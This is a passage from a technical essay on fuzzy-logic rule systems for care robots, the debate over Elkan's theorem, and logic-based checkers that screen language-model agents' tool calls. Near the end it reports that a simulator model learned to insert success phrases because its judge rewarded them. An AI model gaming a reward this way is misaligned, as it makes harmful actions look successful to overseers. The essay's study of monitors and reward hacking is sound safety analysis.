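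- If a rule is missing, some place or transition never appears in the graph. For example, a rule for confused patients is useless if neither the inputs nor another rule can establish confusion.
- If rules contradict each other, the net can reach a point where a statement and its opposite both have tokens.
- If rules are circular, the graph contains a loop.
- If a rule is redundant, firing it adds nothing. A rule for severe illness and a bad mental condition is unnecessary if another rule draws the same conclusion from severe illness alone.

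Dyoub and Lisi found none of these errors in their twelve rules. The only path they describe in detail fires two of the rules, so it could not establish this result by itself. But the result is easy to confirm from the table, because each of its nine cells contains one risk level, each risk level leads to one action, and no action leads back to a risk.

The check for contradictions is less clear when statements can be partly true. Dyoub and Lisi note that tokens for two values of the same property may indicate an inconsistency. But the patient above is at both medium and high risk to some degree, and this is not a contradiction. Her robot lacks a way to choose between two partly supported actions, and checking for contradictions does not provide one.

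Rules can also pass all four checks and still be medically odd. The 2024 version had five labels for each input. For a patient with high severity, the risk was very high if her mental condition was average, only high if it was bad, and very high again if it was very bad. Her rated risk could therefore fall as her mental condition worsened from average to bad. This was probably a slip, and the 2025 table does not contain it. Checking the net would not have revealed it, because each combination of labels had exactly one answer.

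### The factor that the rules left out

Dyoub and Lisi therefore also compare the rules with a reference model, which domain experts are supposed to provide in the same format. This comparison showed that the robot's rules had left out the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The experts' rules for choosing an action were:

```
low risk and low long-term consequences    →  accept the refusal    0.70
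medium risk                                →  try again later       0.80
low risk and medium or high
long-term consequences                     →  try again later       0.80
high risk                                  →  try again now         0.95
```

The omission matters for the patient in the 2024 paper, who has a chronic disease but can live normally if she takes a daily medicine. Her doctor might well rate her condition as mild because the medicine works. The original robot would then accept her refusal every day until she became ill, while the experts' rules would make it try again later.

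The Petri net could not have exposed this gap, because it contains only the statements that appear in the rules. Someone with medical knowledge had to notice the missing statement.

### A test that no patient could pass

After adding the missing factor, Dyoub and Lisi ran two numerical tests from the reference model. In one, the patient's illness is severe to degree 0.9 and her mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The experts required the degree of high risk to be above 0.70, and the model passes:

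```
high risk   min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.90  =  0.72
```

In the other test, the illness is medium to degree 0.9, the mental condition is good to degree 0.8, and the long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8. The degree of "try again later" has to be above 0.70. This conclusion takes two rules, each with a certainty factor of 0.80:

```
low risk          min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.80   =  0.64
try again later   min(0.64, 0.8) × 0.80  =  0.512
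```

In version 2 of the paper, Dyoub and Lisi give the result as 0.64, leaving out the second certainty factor that their formula requires. The model fails the test with either number, but when both factors are included, no patient's inputs could pass. Even if all three conditions held completely, the result would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the robot's model still contains errors. However, both factors of 0.80 also appear in the reference model, so that model fails the test too. Raising one factor to 1 would not be enough, because the patient's result would still be only 0.64. Both factors would have to rise to about 0.94, or the experts would have to accept a result below 0.70.

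The same calculation gives a ceiling for each action in the corrected model:

| Action | Certainty factors on the strongest path | Highest possible degree |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0.80 × 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Try again later | 0.80 × 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Try again now | 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.855 |

Dyoub and Lisi use 0.70 only as a test value. If a designer also made it the minimum for taking an action, the robot could only insist, and could never wait or accept a refusal.

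Longer chains make the problem worse. Five chained rules, each with a factor of 0.90, reduce a fully true condition to 0.59, and ten reduce it to 0.35. Designers who split one rule into three smaller ones lower the result unless they also raise the factors. A serious harm that takes many steps to derive could fall below a threshold that a trivial harm passes in one step. Designers can avoid this by calculating the highest degree each conclusion can reach before they choose its threshold.

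Like the curtain robot's distress score, the final number is hard to interpret, in this case because it combines how true the conditions are with how much the experts trust the rules. A degree of 0.64 can come from fully true conditions and two rules with factors of 0.80, or from partly true conditions and a rule that all the experts trust.

### Sound rules, expert agreement and better health

Verification, the search for structural errors, can show that the rules are well formed. Validation, the comparison with the reference model, can show that the rules agree with what the experts wrote down, but it is only as good as the reference, which in this case contained an impossible requirement. Dyoub and Lisi say that a reference could come from domain experts, legal standards or the moral views of ordinary people, that each has its limits, and that they still have to work out how to build one.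 They also mention an "ethical Turing test", proposed by Anderson and colleagues, which a machine passes if enough of its answers match an ethicist's.

Neither procedure shows that patients do better with the robot. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients who have the robot with similar patients who don't, and record how many doses they take, how their health develops and how often they feel pressured. Dyoub and Lisi present the case as an illustration and report no such trial.

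The rules also do not predict what the robot's own action will achieve. They derive a risk from the patient's condition and treat trying again as a way to reduce it. A patient who refuses because the pills make her sick may keep refusing however often the robot asks. Consulting the doctor might help her more. Dyoub and Lisi mentioned this as a possible response in 2024, but the 2025 model does not include it.

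### Three risks instead of one

The 2025 model calculates only the risk of physical harm, so a robot that pesters a patient all day registers no cost. *ff4ERA* (2025), a framework from the same research group, adds the violation of the patient's autonomy and the loss of her trust. For each risk, it multiplies the level by a certainty factor and by a weight for the importance of the risk. In the published example, the patient has a high temperature and a serious illness:

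| Risk | Level (%) | Certainty | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

The developers conclude that preventing physical harm should have the highest priority. That is plausible for this patient, but multiplying by certainty is a strange way to reach that conclusion, because the risk appears smaller when the experts have less confidence in a rule. In the developers' test, the score for physical harm fell from about 45 to 0 as the certainty fell from 1 to 0. A grave but poorly understood danger would therefore look like no danger. The safety filter by Seo and colleagues did the opposite and treated uncertain predictions as dangerous.

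The effect is even stranger for autonomy, because the factor of 0.648 measures how certain the experts are that the violation is *low*. If they became completely certain, the score would rise from 4.57 to 7.05.

The weights raise the same difficulty that Dyoub and Lisi had found in MedEthEx. They come from pairwise comparisons, and for simplicity the developers assumed a single expert. This expert rates physical harm as 3 times as important as autonomy, and autonomy as 3 times as important as trust. To be consistent, the expert should rate physical harm as 9 times as important as trust, but the rating is 5. A consistency ratio measures such mismatches, and anything below 0.10 is acceptable. The developers report a ratio of 0.69 and say that the judgements may need revision, but they still use the resulting weights.

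The judgements were in fact acceptable, and the error was in the arithmetic. The ratio depends on the largest eigenvalue of the comparison table, which is exactly 3 if three risks are compared with perfect consistency. Here it is 3.0385:

```
(3.0385 − 3) / 2 / 0.58  =  0.033
```

Similar slips affected the weights, which should be about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. Physical harm still ranks first by a wide margin, but autonomy, with a score of about 4.3, now ranks above trust, with 3.7.

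### What happens when the inputs change

*ff4ERA* also tested how the scores respond when one input varies at a time, which few of the other projects did. It required a higher input to always produce a higher score. Blood pressure and temperature met this requirement, and the patient's mental state made almost no difference. But as the severity of the illness rose from low to high, the score for physical harm first fell and then rose.

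The patient's high temperature triggers the rule for high physical harm however severe her illness is. When the illness reaches the medium range, the rule for medium harm also fires, and defuzzification averages the two conclusions, which causes the dip. A feverish patient therefore seems to be in less danger when she is also moderately ill. The developers call this an expected result of overlapping curves and suggest narrowing or shifting them. As with the effect of age on the curtain robot, someone reading the rules would probably not spot the dip.

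Another requirement was that several factors together should always have more influence than some of them alone. The rule for high physical harm connects severity, blood pressure and temperature with "or", so only the largest degree counts, and three alarming signs have the same effect as the most alarming one alone. The developers still count this as meeting the requirement.

They then varied many inputs together and found that the experts' weights and certainty factors influenced the scores most. They regard this as confirming the design, but it also means the result depends heavily on numbers somebody chose before the robot met the patient.

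The rules for autonomy have gaps that the structural check described earlier is meant to find. The rules use three labels each for the patient's competence, the robot's insistence and the clarity of the refusal, which makes 27 combinations. If "unclear" means low clarity, as it does in the example, no rule covers 6 of them. In one of these, a moderately competent patient clearly refuses while the robot insists strongly. The patient's autonomy is plainly at stake, but no rule fires, so there is nothing to defuzzify.

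The scores also don't determine which action the robot should take. The developers list several options, including repeating the recommendation, alerting a caregiver and waiting, but they were still working on the part that would choose among them. The calculation of physical harm has no effect rules and uses only the patient's condition, so it gives the same result whether the robot insists or leaves.

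### Fuzzy rules in a flight simulator

In the master's thesis *Design of Ethical Autonomous Agents for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Fuzzy Logic*, Smith (2022) wrote fuzzy rules based on utilitarianism for a drone that has to make an emergency landing and choose between options with different ethical implications. He built the rules with Matlab's fuzzy logic tools and connected them to the X-Plane flight simulator to check that the system carried out the ethical decision correctly. The system also shows the user a graphical explanation of its choice.

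A simulator can reveal faults that a Petri net cannot, such as a correct decision that never reaches the flight controls. But Smith tested only one emergency scenario, whereas Dennis and Fisher's model checker checked every combination of four landing sites for a similar aircraft. Simulation also cannot show whether the rules rank the landing options correctly. If the rules gave too little weight to people on a road, the simulated drone would land there as instructed.

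## The dispute over whether fuzzy logic is sound

Both care robots combined their degrees with Zadeh's operators, which many cameras and gearboxes also use. Elkan (1993), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, argued that these products succeed for reasons that have little to do with fuzzy logic, and that the logic reduces to ordinary true-or-false logic under a condition that looks reasonable. Elkan, Berenji and colleagues (1994) published a revised version under the same title, together with fifteen replies and an answer from Elkan. Much of the dispute arises because a number between 0 and 1 can mean two different things.

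### Borderline states and unknown states

Suppose a robot assigns 0.6 to "the user is distressed". If 0.6 is a membership degree, it describes how far she counts as distressed, and she may be a borderline case even if the robot knows her pulse, her expression and everything she has said. If 0.6 is a probability, it describes the robot's uncertainty. For example, she may be behind a closed door, either plainly distressed or plainly calm, with evidence that slightly favours distress. Opening the door would move that probability close to 0 or 1, but seeing a borderline user might leave her membership degree at 0.6.

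An action checker needs to know both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Take two intended actions, with invented numbers:

| Intended action | Probability of harm | Severity of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains and slightly embarrass the user | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hand over a pill from a bottle with a smudged label, which may kill her | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

A checker that receives only the number 0.05 has to treat these actions alike, but they call for different responses. The embarrassment is certain, so more information will not reduce it, and the robot should ask whether she minds. With the pill, the robot should look up the prescription first, because what it finds could remove nearly all the risk or rule the pill out.

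### Elkan's theorem

To Zadeh's minimum, maximum and one-minus operators, Elkan added the requirement that logically equivalent sentences must have the same degree. In the 1993 version, "equivalent" meant equivalent in ordinary logic. He then took this pair of sentences:

```
not (A and not B)
B or (not A and not B)
```

In ordinary logic, both are ways of writing "if A, then B". They are false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. But suppose that A is "the patient is ill", with degree 0.2, and B is "the patient is distressed", with degree 0.4:

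```
not (A and not B)         1 − min(0.2, 0.6)         =  0.8
B or (not A and not B)    max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6))   =  0.6
```

The results differ, so under Elkan's requirement no patient could have these two degrees. If *a* and *b* are the degrees of A and B, the results differ whenever *a* < *b* < 1 − *a*. Swapping or negating A and B rules out all the other combinations except *b* = *a* and *b* = 1 − *a*. Any two sentences must therefore have equal degrees or degrees that add up to 1, which leaves at most two values for the whole knowledge base. If it contains one sentence with degree 1, every other sentence must have degree 1 or 0, so nobody can be distressed to degree 0.6.

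There is a quicker way to see this. If A is plainly false, so that *a* is 0, the calculation becomes:

```
not (A and not B)         1 − min(0, 1 − b)         =  1
B or (not A and not B)    max(b, min(1, 1 − b))     =  max(b, 1 − b)
```

These results agree only if *b* is 0 or 1.

Klir and Yuan objected that Elkan's proof uses eight equivalences while his theorem mentions only one. Elkan answered that he meant a pattern in which A and B can stand for any sentences, including negated ones, and the proof works on that reading. *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) gave simpler proofs to clarify what the result means. A review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) called the result an "almost obvious fact". The real disagreement is over whether fuzzy logic should accept the requirement.

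### The law that fuzzy logic gives up

The expression max(*b*, 1 − *b*) is the degree of "B or not B". Ordinary logic counts this sentence as true whatever B is, a principle called the law of excluded middle. In fuzzy logic, "distressed or not distressed" has a degree of only 0.5 for a half-distressed patient. Ruspini, Yager and Zadeh each pointed out that Elkan's equivalence depends on this law, because one of his sentences can be rewritten like this:

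```
B or (not A and not B)    =    (not A or B) and (B or not B)
```

For the patient above, "not A or B" has degree 0.8, the same as Elkan's other sentence. "B or not B" has degree 0.6, which lowers the result to 0.6 and accounts for the whole difference.

Supporters of fuzzy logic had deliberately given up the law of excluded middle, because a borderline patient is neither plainly distressed nor plainly not distressed. Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that nobody in the field had seriously proposed Elkan's requirement. Without that requirement, his theorem shows only that fuzzy logic differs from ordinary logic.

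Elkan had tried to answer this reply in advance. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians use because it demands constructive proofs, also rejects excluded middle, yet fuzzy logic still collapses if it must satisfy intuitionistic equivalences. But intuitionistic logic accepts "not not (B or not B)". Two negations cancel in fuzzy logic, since 1 − (1 − *b*) = *b*, so accepting this sentence there means accepting excluded middle. Ruspini concluded that Elkan had shown only that fuzzy logic is neither classical nor intuitionistic.

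This seems right, but giving up excluded middle has a cost for people who edit rules. Suppose a checker has one rule for blocking an action:

```
block  if  ill
```

A designer wants the robot to explain itself differently to distressed and calm patients, and splits the rule:

```
block  if  ill and distressed
block  if  ill and not distressed
```

In ordinary logic, the checker still blocks the same actions. But if a patient is fully ill and distressed to degree 0.5, the original rule gives "block" a degree of 1, while each new rule gives it only 0.5. A checker that takes the highest degree and blocks at 0.6 or above would now allow the action. A conflict checker based on ordinary logic, such as the one by Feng and colleagues, would treat the two versions as the same. Elkan similarly warned in his answer that engineers might unknowingly use his equivalence when they compile a knowledge base.

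The philosopher Pelletier raised a separate objection to fuzzy logics that can also express that a sentence has exactly a certain degree of truth. In such a logic, the statements "A does not have degree *k*", one for every number *k* from 0 to 1, cannot all be true, but any finite selection of them can. A proof uses only finitely many statements, so no sound proof system can derive the contradiction. Pelletier recommended logics with a finite number of degrees, which avoid the problem. An action checker would lose little by following this advice, since no sensor distinguishes infinitely many levels of distress.

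### Dead and alive

De Silva and Attikiouzel thought fuzzy logic had a problem even before any theorem was considered. In their example, a plane carrying John Doe has crashed somewhere remote, and nobody knows whether he survived. If "John Doe is alive" gets 0.5, then "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5. Fuzzy logic takes the minimum of the two values for "and", so "John Doe is both dead and alive" gets 0.5 too, although any sensible person would give it 0.

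Dubois, Prade and Smets had a good answer to examples of this kind. John Doe is either dead or alive, so the 0.5 measures ignorance, and the operators for partial truth do not apply to it. By contrast, a man of 1.75 metres may be tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5 even though his height is known exactly. Similarly, a nurse who says that a patient "is and isn't" distressed may be describing the patient accurately.

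The answer requires designers to establish what each number measures before the robot combines it with another. For example, taking the minimum of the certainty values in Arkin's governor for "combatant" and "not a combatant" would repeat the mistake about John Doe. Some readings also mix the two meanings. If a blurred camera image gives "distressed" a score of 0.5, the patient may be a borderline case, or the image may be too poor to tell.

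The alternative "and" that adds the two degrees and subtracts 1 avoids the contradiction, because "distressed and not distressed" then gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. With the matching "or", which adds the degrees up to a maximum of 1, "distressed or not distressed" gets 1. But as Klir and Yuan noted, systems that keep these laws lose others. With these operators, if "distressed" has a degree of 0.6, "distressed and distressed" gets only 0.2, so a rule that repeats a condition by mistake treats a borderline patient as nearly calm.

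### Why fuzzy controllers work

The theoretical objections did not stop the products from working. Pelletier admitted that logicians like himself had "pretty much sneered at fuzzy logic", yet he owned an excellent fuzzy-logic camera. Elkan explained such successes by the way engineers build controllers:

- They use few rules, usually under 100 and often under 20.
- The rules lead directly from sensor readings to settings, without passing through chains of intermediate conclusions.
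- The rules record simple correlations and do not need a causal model of the process.
- Engineers or learning programs adjust the numbers repeatedly after observing how the controller performs.

These features let an engineer find which part of the controller to change when it performs poorly overall. In a camera that steadies a shaky picture, the engineer can alter one number, see the effect at once and change it back if the picture gets worse. Because the controller has few rules and doesn't chain them together, the change is unlikely to upset something else. Elkan concluded that other rule-based methods with adjustable numbers would probably work as well.

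Berenji replied that fuzzy sets let controllers work with so few rules. A condition such as "the speed is high" covers a wide range of readings, and the controller blends the conclusions of neighbouring rules. Elkan agreed that this blending is an important advantage, but noted that the number of rules still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Elkan also searched databases covering more than 1.3 million papers and found no expert system in real use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Expert systems are programs for tasks such as diagnosis, which need more elaborate inference than controlling a camera does. Several respondents named Cadiag-2, a medical diagnosis program, but according to Elkan the published papers described it as undergoing clinical trials. In *Elkan’s ‘Paradox’ and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk later rejected the division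 between controllers and expert systems, but added that supporters still have to show why fuzzy logic is the right tool for vagueness and uncertainty.

### Rare harms provide little feedback

An action checker can meet some of Elkan's conditions. Dyoub and Lisi's care robot had only twelve rules and reached an action in two steps. But predicting side effects requires longer chains of inference, like the workshop robot's from solvent to injury, and feedback is the hardest condition to meet.

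If a robot checks 20 actions a day and wrongly allows a serious injury once in 10,000 actions, it will cause one injury every 500 days on average. Recording ten injuries would take nearly 14 years, and ten cases would be little help in deciding which of the curtain robot's 81 rules to change. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would provide ten cases in five days, but ten people would be injured. Simulations can supply more cases if they represent the harm correctly. Carers could also review the robot's decisions, but their approval can't replace data on injuries.

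When feedback is scarce, it helps to check how much a program's decisions depend on its exact numbers. Chandrasekaran described an experiment in which researchers used coarser certainty factors in the rules of Mycin, an early program for medical diagnosis. Mycin solved the same cases just as well, because its rules strongly supported the right conclusions and barely supported the wrong ones. But for the patient who refused her medicine, small differences between certainty factors decided the action. Designers could run the same test on a care robot by rounding its numbers and seeing which decisions change. They could then have the robot refer those cases to a person.

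### The case for expected harm

De Silva and Attikiouzel wanted machines to use probability. They relied on an argument by Richard Cox that any other way of reasoning with numbers about incomplete knowledge leads to contradictions. A checker built this way would calculate expected harm. It multiplies the probability of each harmful outcome by its severity and adds up the results. Suppose that a fatal reaction counts as 100, a relapse as 60 and nausea as 5:

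```
give the pill now     0.02 × 100  +  0.30 × 5   =  3.5
wait for a doctor     0.10 × 60                 =  6.0
```

The robot should give the pill. If it can also phone the pharmacist, it can calculate the expected harm of phoning first, so the method can favour gathering information without a special rule. Probabilities can also be tested against events, since about one in ten actions with a 10 per cent risk of harm should lead to harm. There is no comparable test of whether a patient was distressed to degree 0.6.

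The severity scale has to show how many times worse one harm is than another, but a membership degree for "serious" usually does not. A broken hip and a death may both be serious to degree 1, but few people would accept the same risk of each.

Probability also handles connections between facts better than a fixed operator, though Elkan chose an awkward example to show this. He defined a watermelon as a melon that is red inside and green outside. If the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8, the minimum gives 0.5 for a watermelon. Elkan thought the answer should be higher because the two signs support each other. But Dubois, Prade and Smets pointed out that probability would not give more than 0.5 either, since a melon can't be more likely to be red and green than to be red. Probability can, however, raise the estimate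 for red flesh after somebody sees the green rind.

Such connections matter greatly for safety. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 cases will both fail once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but they may fail together once in 100 if the same power cut disables both. Zadeh objected that designers who combine uncertain rules often have to assume independence without good grounds. Expected harm also leaves designers short of feedback about rare harms, but it lets them estimate how likely a rare accident is from more frequent events, such as smudged labels and missed phone calls, if they know how these events are connected.

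### The case for degrees

Probability applies to events that either happen or do not. Before a robot can estimate "a 60 per cent chance of distress", somebody has to define distress, and a sharp definition brings back the jump at the cut-off. Zadeh added that people often know the chances only vaguely, as in "if the dose is small, recovery is very likely". Fuzzy logic can represent "small" and "very likely" without false precision. He conceded that combining several such statements may give an answer too vague to be useful, and that the calculation can take a lot of computation.

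It is still unclear what a degree of 0.6 measures. Elkan suggested that the degree to which a person 1.80 metres in height is tall might be the probability that somebody would call them tall. For distress, one could show 100 carers the same patient, and if 60 called her distressed, the degree would be 0.6. The number would then come from a survey rather than the designer's judgement, but this does not justify Zadeh's operators. Presumably no carer would call her both distressed and not distressed, so that description would get 0, whereas the minimum, Zadeh's operator for "and", gives 0.4. If 50 of the 100 carers called her ill, the number who called her both distressed and ill could be anything from 10 to 50, but the minimum would always give 0.5.

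Chandrasekaran doubted that there is any single rule for combining such judgements. His group found that medical experts combined evidence differently from one disease to another, so they recorded these combinations separately and kept the chains to two or three steps. For a care robot, this would mean asking carers what a fast pulse and a flushed face suggest together, instead of calculating the answer from a separate degree for each sign.

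### Logics that keep degrees and uncertainty apart

Possibilistic logic, which Dubois, Prade and Smets presented as the proper tool for uncertainty, gives each true-or-false statement two numbers. Its possibility measures how compatible it is with what is known. Its necessity measures how far the available knowledge makes it certain, and equals one minus the possibility of the opposite. If nothing is known about John Doe, the numbers are:

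| Statement | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| John Doe is alive | 1 | 0 |
| John Doe is dead | 1 | 0 |
| John Doe is both | 0 | 0 |

A probability of 0.5 can mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none, but these numbers mean that there is none. This distinction would help with the poorly understood dangers that *ff4ERA* would score close to zero. Possibilistic logic would still treat such a danger as fully possible, which would give the robot a reason to investigate. Fuzzy sets can supply the possibilities. If the robot knows only that a visitor is tall, the possibility that he is 1.75 metres tall is the degree to which that height counts as tall.

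Possibilistic logic also treats long chains of rules differently from Dyoub and Lisi's system. A conclusion's necessity is at least that of the weakest rule used to derive it, so ten rules with a necessity of 0.9 still give at least 0.9, whereas multiplying certainty factors would give 0.35. The robot therefore doesn't discount a harm just because it is many steps away, but it can become overconfident, because ten slightly doubtful steps are usually more doubtful than one. Necessity values mainly rank possibilities, so multiplying them by severity would not give an expected harm.

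Some later logics combine fuzzy logic with ordinary probability in two layers. The inner layer contains events such as "the pill kills her", which either happen or do not, and their probabilities follow the usual laws. The outer layer contains graded statements about those events. "The harm is probable" is true to a degree equal to the probability of the harm. "The harm is grave" can have a separate degree of truth.

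Even then, a rule that blocks an action when the harm is "probable and grave" would give the curtains and the smudged bottle the same degree, min(1, 0.05) = 0.05. The designer needs separate rules for them:

```
ask the user         if  the harm is probable and not grave
check the facts      if  the harm is grave and not probable
```

For the curtains, "ask the user" gets min(1, 0.95) = 0.95 and "check the facts" gets 0. For the pill, the two values are swapped.

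## Logic checks on what language-model agents are about to do

The care robots had to turn a pulse or a facial expression into a statement before any rule could apply to it. In a language-model agent, the model already writes each intended action as a tool call, which names a function in another program and supplies its arguments. A checker can read an argument, such as the amount of a refund, directly from the call before that program runs the function.

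A language model can write a plausible call to another program without any record of how it worked out what the call would achieve. Etzioni and Weld's softbot also sent commands to other programs, but its planner worked out each command's effects from action descriptions. A checker that takes the consequences of a language model's call into account therefore has to predict them itself.

### A refund of 800 dollars

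Suppose a customer-service agent proposes a refund of 800 dollars, and company policy requires a manager's approval for any refund above 500. The checker holds the policy as a formula, and takes its facts from the call and the company's records:

```
policy:    refund and amount > 500  →  approved
call:      refund, amount = 800
records:   not approved
```

The checker passes all of this to an SMT solver, which can handle arithmetic as well as logic. Since 800 is more than 500, the policy requires `approved` to be true, but the records make it false. No values satisfy all three lines, so the solver reports a contradiction and the checker blocks the call. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system by Winston and colleagues that runs a solver on every call in this way.

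A simple comparison would have been enough for this rule. A solver is more useful when many rules interact or some values are unknown. Suppose the records contain nothing about approval. The formulas are then consistent, because the solver can set `approved` to true, and a checker that blocks only contradictions lets the refund through. A stricter checker asks the solver whether a violation is possible:

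```
refund and amount = 800 and amount > 500 and not approved
```

Nothing in the records rules this out, so the stricter checker blocks the call until an approval appears.

The solver compares the call with a rule. Neither question is about the refund's consequences, so the solver's answer would be the same even if the payment emptied the company's account.

### Fixed rules and weighted rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, do without a solver. Each rule in their language names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, the agent must ask the user to confirm. A rule for the refund could look like this, with `!` for "not":

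```
rule @large_refund
trigger  Refund
check    amount_above_500
         !approved
enforce  user_inspection
end
```

A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or make the language model reconsider. In Wang and colleagues' tests, such rules prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions, every hazardous action in ten categories of robot task, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. The checks added only milliseconds of delay.

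Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, built a checker for agents that use websites. The language model GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and writes them in a logic that can express order in time. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent uses a set of tools to decide which of the rules' conditions are true. It then combines the relevant rules by weight, because some of the extracted rules may be wrong and treating them all as absolute would block too many harmless actions. If *w* is the total weight of the rules obeyed in each case, the calculation is:

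```
P(act)  =  e^w(act) / (e^w(act) + e^w(refrain))
allow if P(act) − P(refrain) >= ε
```

The refund example can be worked through with invented numbers and the approval rule as the only rule. Acting breaks the rule and refraining obeys it. If the rule has a weight of 2, P(act) is 0.12 and P(refrain) is 0.88. The difference is −0.76, which is below an ε of −0.1, so ShieldAgent blocks the refund. If training had given the rule a weight of 0.1, the difference would be −0.05 and ShieldAgent would allow the refund, even though the logic establishes the violation in both cases.

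Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on their own benchmark, where it detected 90.1 per cent of rule violations and raised false alarms in 4.8 per cent of harmless cases. It compares taking an action with not taking it, but only by which rules each option would obey. Like AgentSpec, it checks rules and does not predict consequences.

### A solver that judges answers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks. It examines a chatbot's answers rather than tool calls, but its developers have measured how well the whole process works, from ordinary language to a solver's verdict. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe how language models first translate a company's policy into formulas, which experts can correct. Three language models then translate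 each answer into premises and a conclusion, and the solver compares these with the policy.

In their example, a senior citizen with 35.40 dollars asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The low-season fee is 37.50 dollars, and seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee. With 10 per cent tax, that comes to 35.75. But visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar, as long as they accept a smaller discount of 25 per cent:

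```
fee:         37.50 × 0.75 + 10               =  38.125
payment:     15 in credit (cost 9) + 23.125  =  32.125
with tax:    32.125 × 1.10                   =  35.34
```

She can get in with six cents to spare. The solver found this route and reported that the chatbot's "no" did not follow from the policy. Two language models had accepted that "no".

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, without letting experts correct the policies. In those 1,689 decisions it approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. They report a soundness of 99.4 per cent, which is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. Of the answers the service approved, 5.6 per cent were wrong, and it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9 per cent. Language models acting as judges without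 a solver approved 32.4 per cent of the correct answers, and 7.6 per cent of their approvals were wrong.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". An and colleagues tested the service and measured an overall accuracy of 42.4 per cent.

They consider the low approval rate acceptable because a rejected answer can be sent back for revision or passed to a member of staff. On expert-corrected policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. A checker for tool calls with the original approval rate of 14.9 per cent would be hard to use, because about 85 of every 100 permitted refunds would go to staff.

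### Predicting from descriptions of the tools

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) returns to something like the action descriptions in STRIPS, giving each tool a precondition, which its inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which describes what it returns. Before the agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan with branches, and a verification program follows every branch and tracks what must be true at each point.

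In one example, an airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has checked that the passenger has not already flown. The language model's plan looks up the reservation, checks whether the customer booked within the past 24 hours, and cancels if so. The verifier finds that the plan can cancel without checking for past flights, so it rejects the plan and returns the reason. The language model can then try again up to eight times.

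A plan for the refund could ask for approval only when the amount is above 500. Where the two branches meet again, the verifier knows this much:

```
amount <= 500  or  approved
```

That is enough to prove that the next step, the refund, obeys the policy, even though nobody yet knows the amount. The method can also detect a missing later step. One rule in the tests requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A checker that examines one call at a time can approve the write but cannot establish that the agent will then read the file back.

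Since a language model may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each tool call against the rules before it runs. Soteria's agents broke no rules on 207 tasks with four language models, but this was almost guaranteed because the scoring used the same formulas that the monitor enforced. While reviewing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some of the formulas.

The share of tasks completed is more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56 per cent with AgentSpec, the best alternative. On long tasks with files and documents, however, no model got above 18.6 per cent with Soteria.

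A further test separates prediction from rule checking. GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times in 50 airline tasks when it followed an unverified plan. Verifying the plan reduced this to 10, and only the monitor, which checks each call against the rules, reduced it to 0. Verification alone raised the share of completed tasks, including those that broke rules, from 54 to 56 per cent, a difference of one task. In this test, most of the protection came from the monitor, and there was little sign that predicting the plan's course helped by itself.

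Like Weld and Etzioni's planner, the verifier can't derive a consequence that the descriptions leave out, such as a refund canceling the customer's warranty.

### Predicting with a language model

A language model can predict a tool's response without written rules about the tool's effects. ToolEmu, from 2023, was an early system of this kind. According to Wang and colleagues, it used a language model to simulate the possible outcomes of an agent's actions before execution. They considered it effective at identifying risks, but hard to interpret and unable to block anything.

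*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen language models, measures how accurate such simulations are. Language models received the history of a task and the agent's next action, and predicted what the tool or computer would return. Another language model compared 2,170 of these predictions with the real responses and scored them for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The developers' own model had the highest average, 58.71 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.25. GPT-5.4 did best on calls to tools such as file systems and databases, with 70.10. No model scored above 37.82 on web searches.

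These marks are not percentages of correct predictions, because a simulated reply can earn marks for its format and style while getting the facts wrong. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five. If the simulator produces a refund receipt with the right layout but a made-up account balance, a safety check cannot use it to determine whether the payment would overdraw the account.

Training can make this worse. The Qwen developers found during training that their model had learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions because the judge rewarded them, and they took measures against this. A simulator that inserted such phrases would make harmful calls look like successes.

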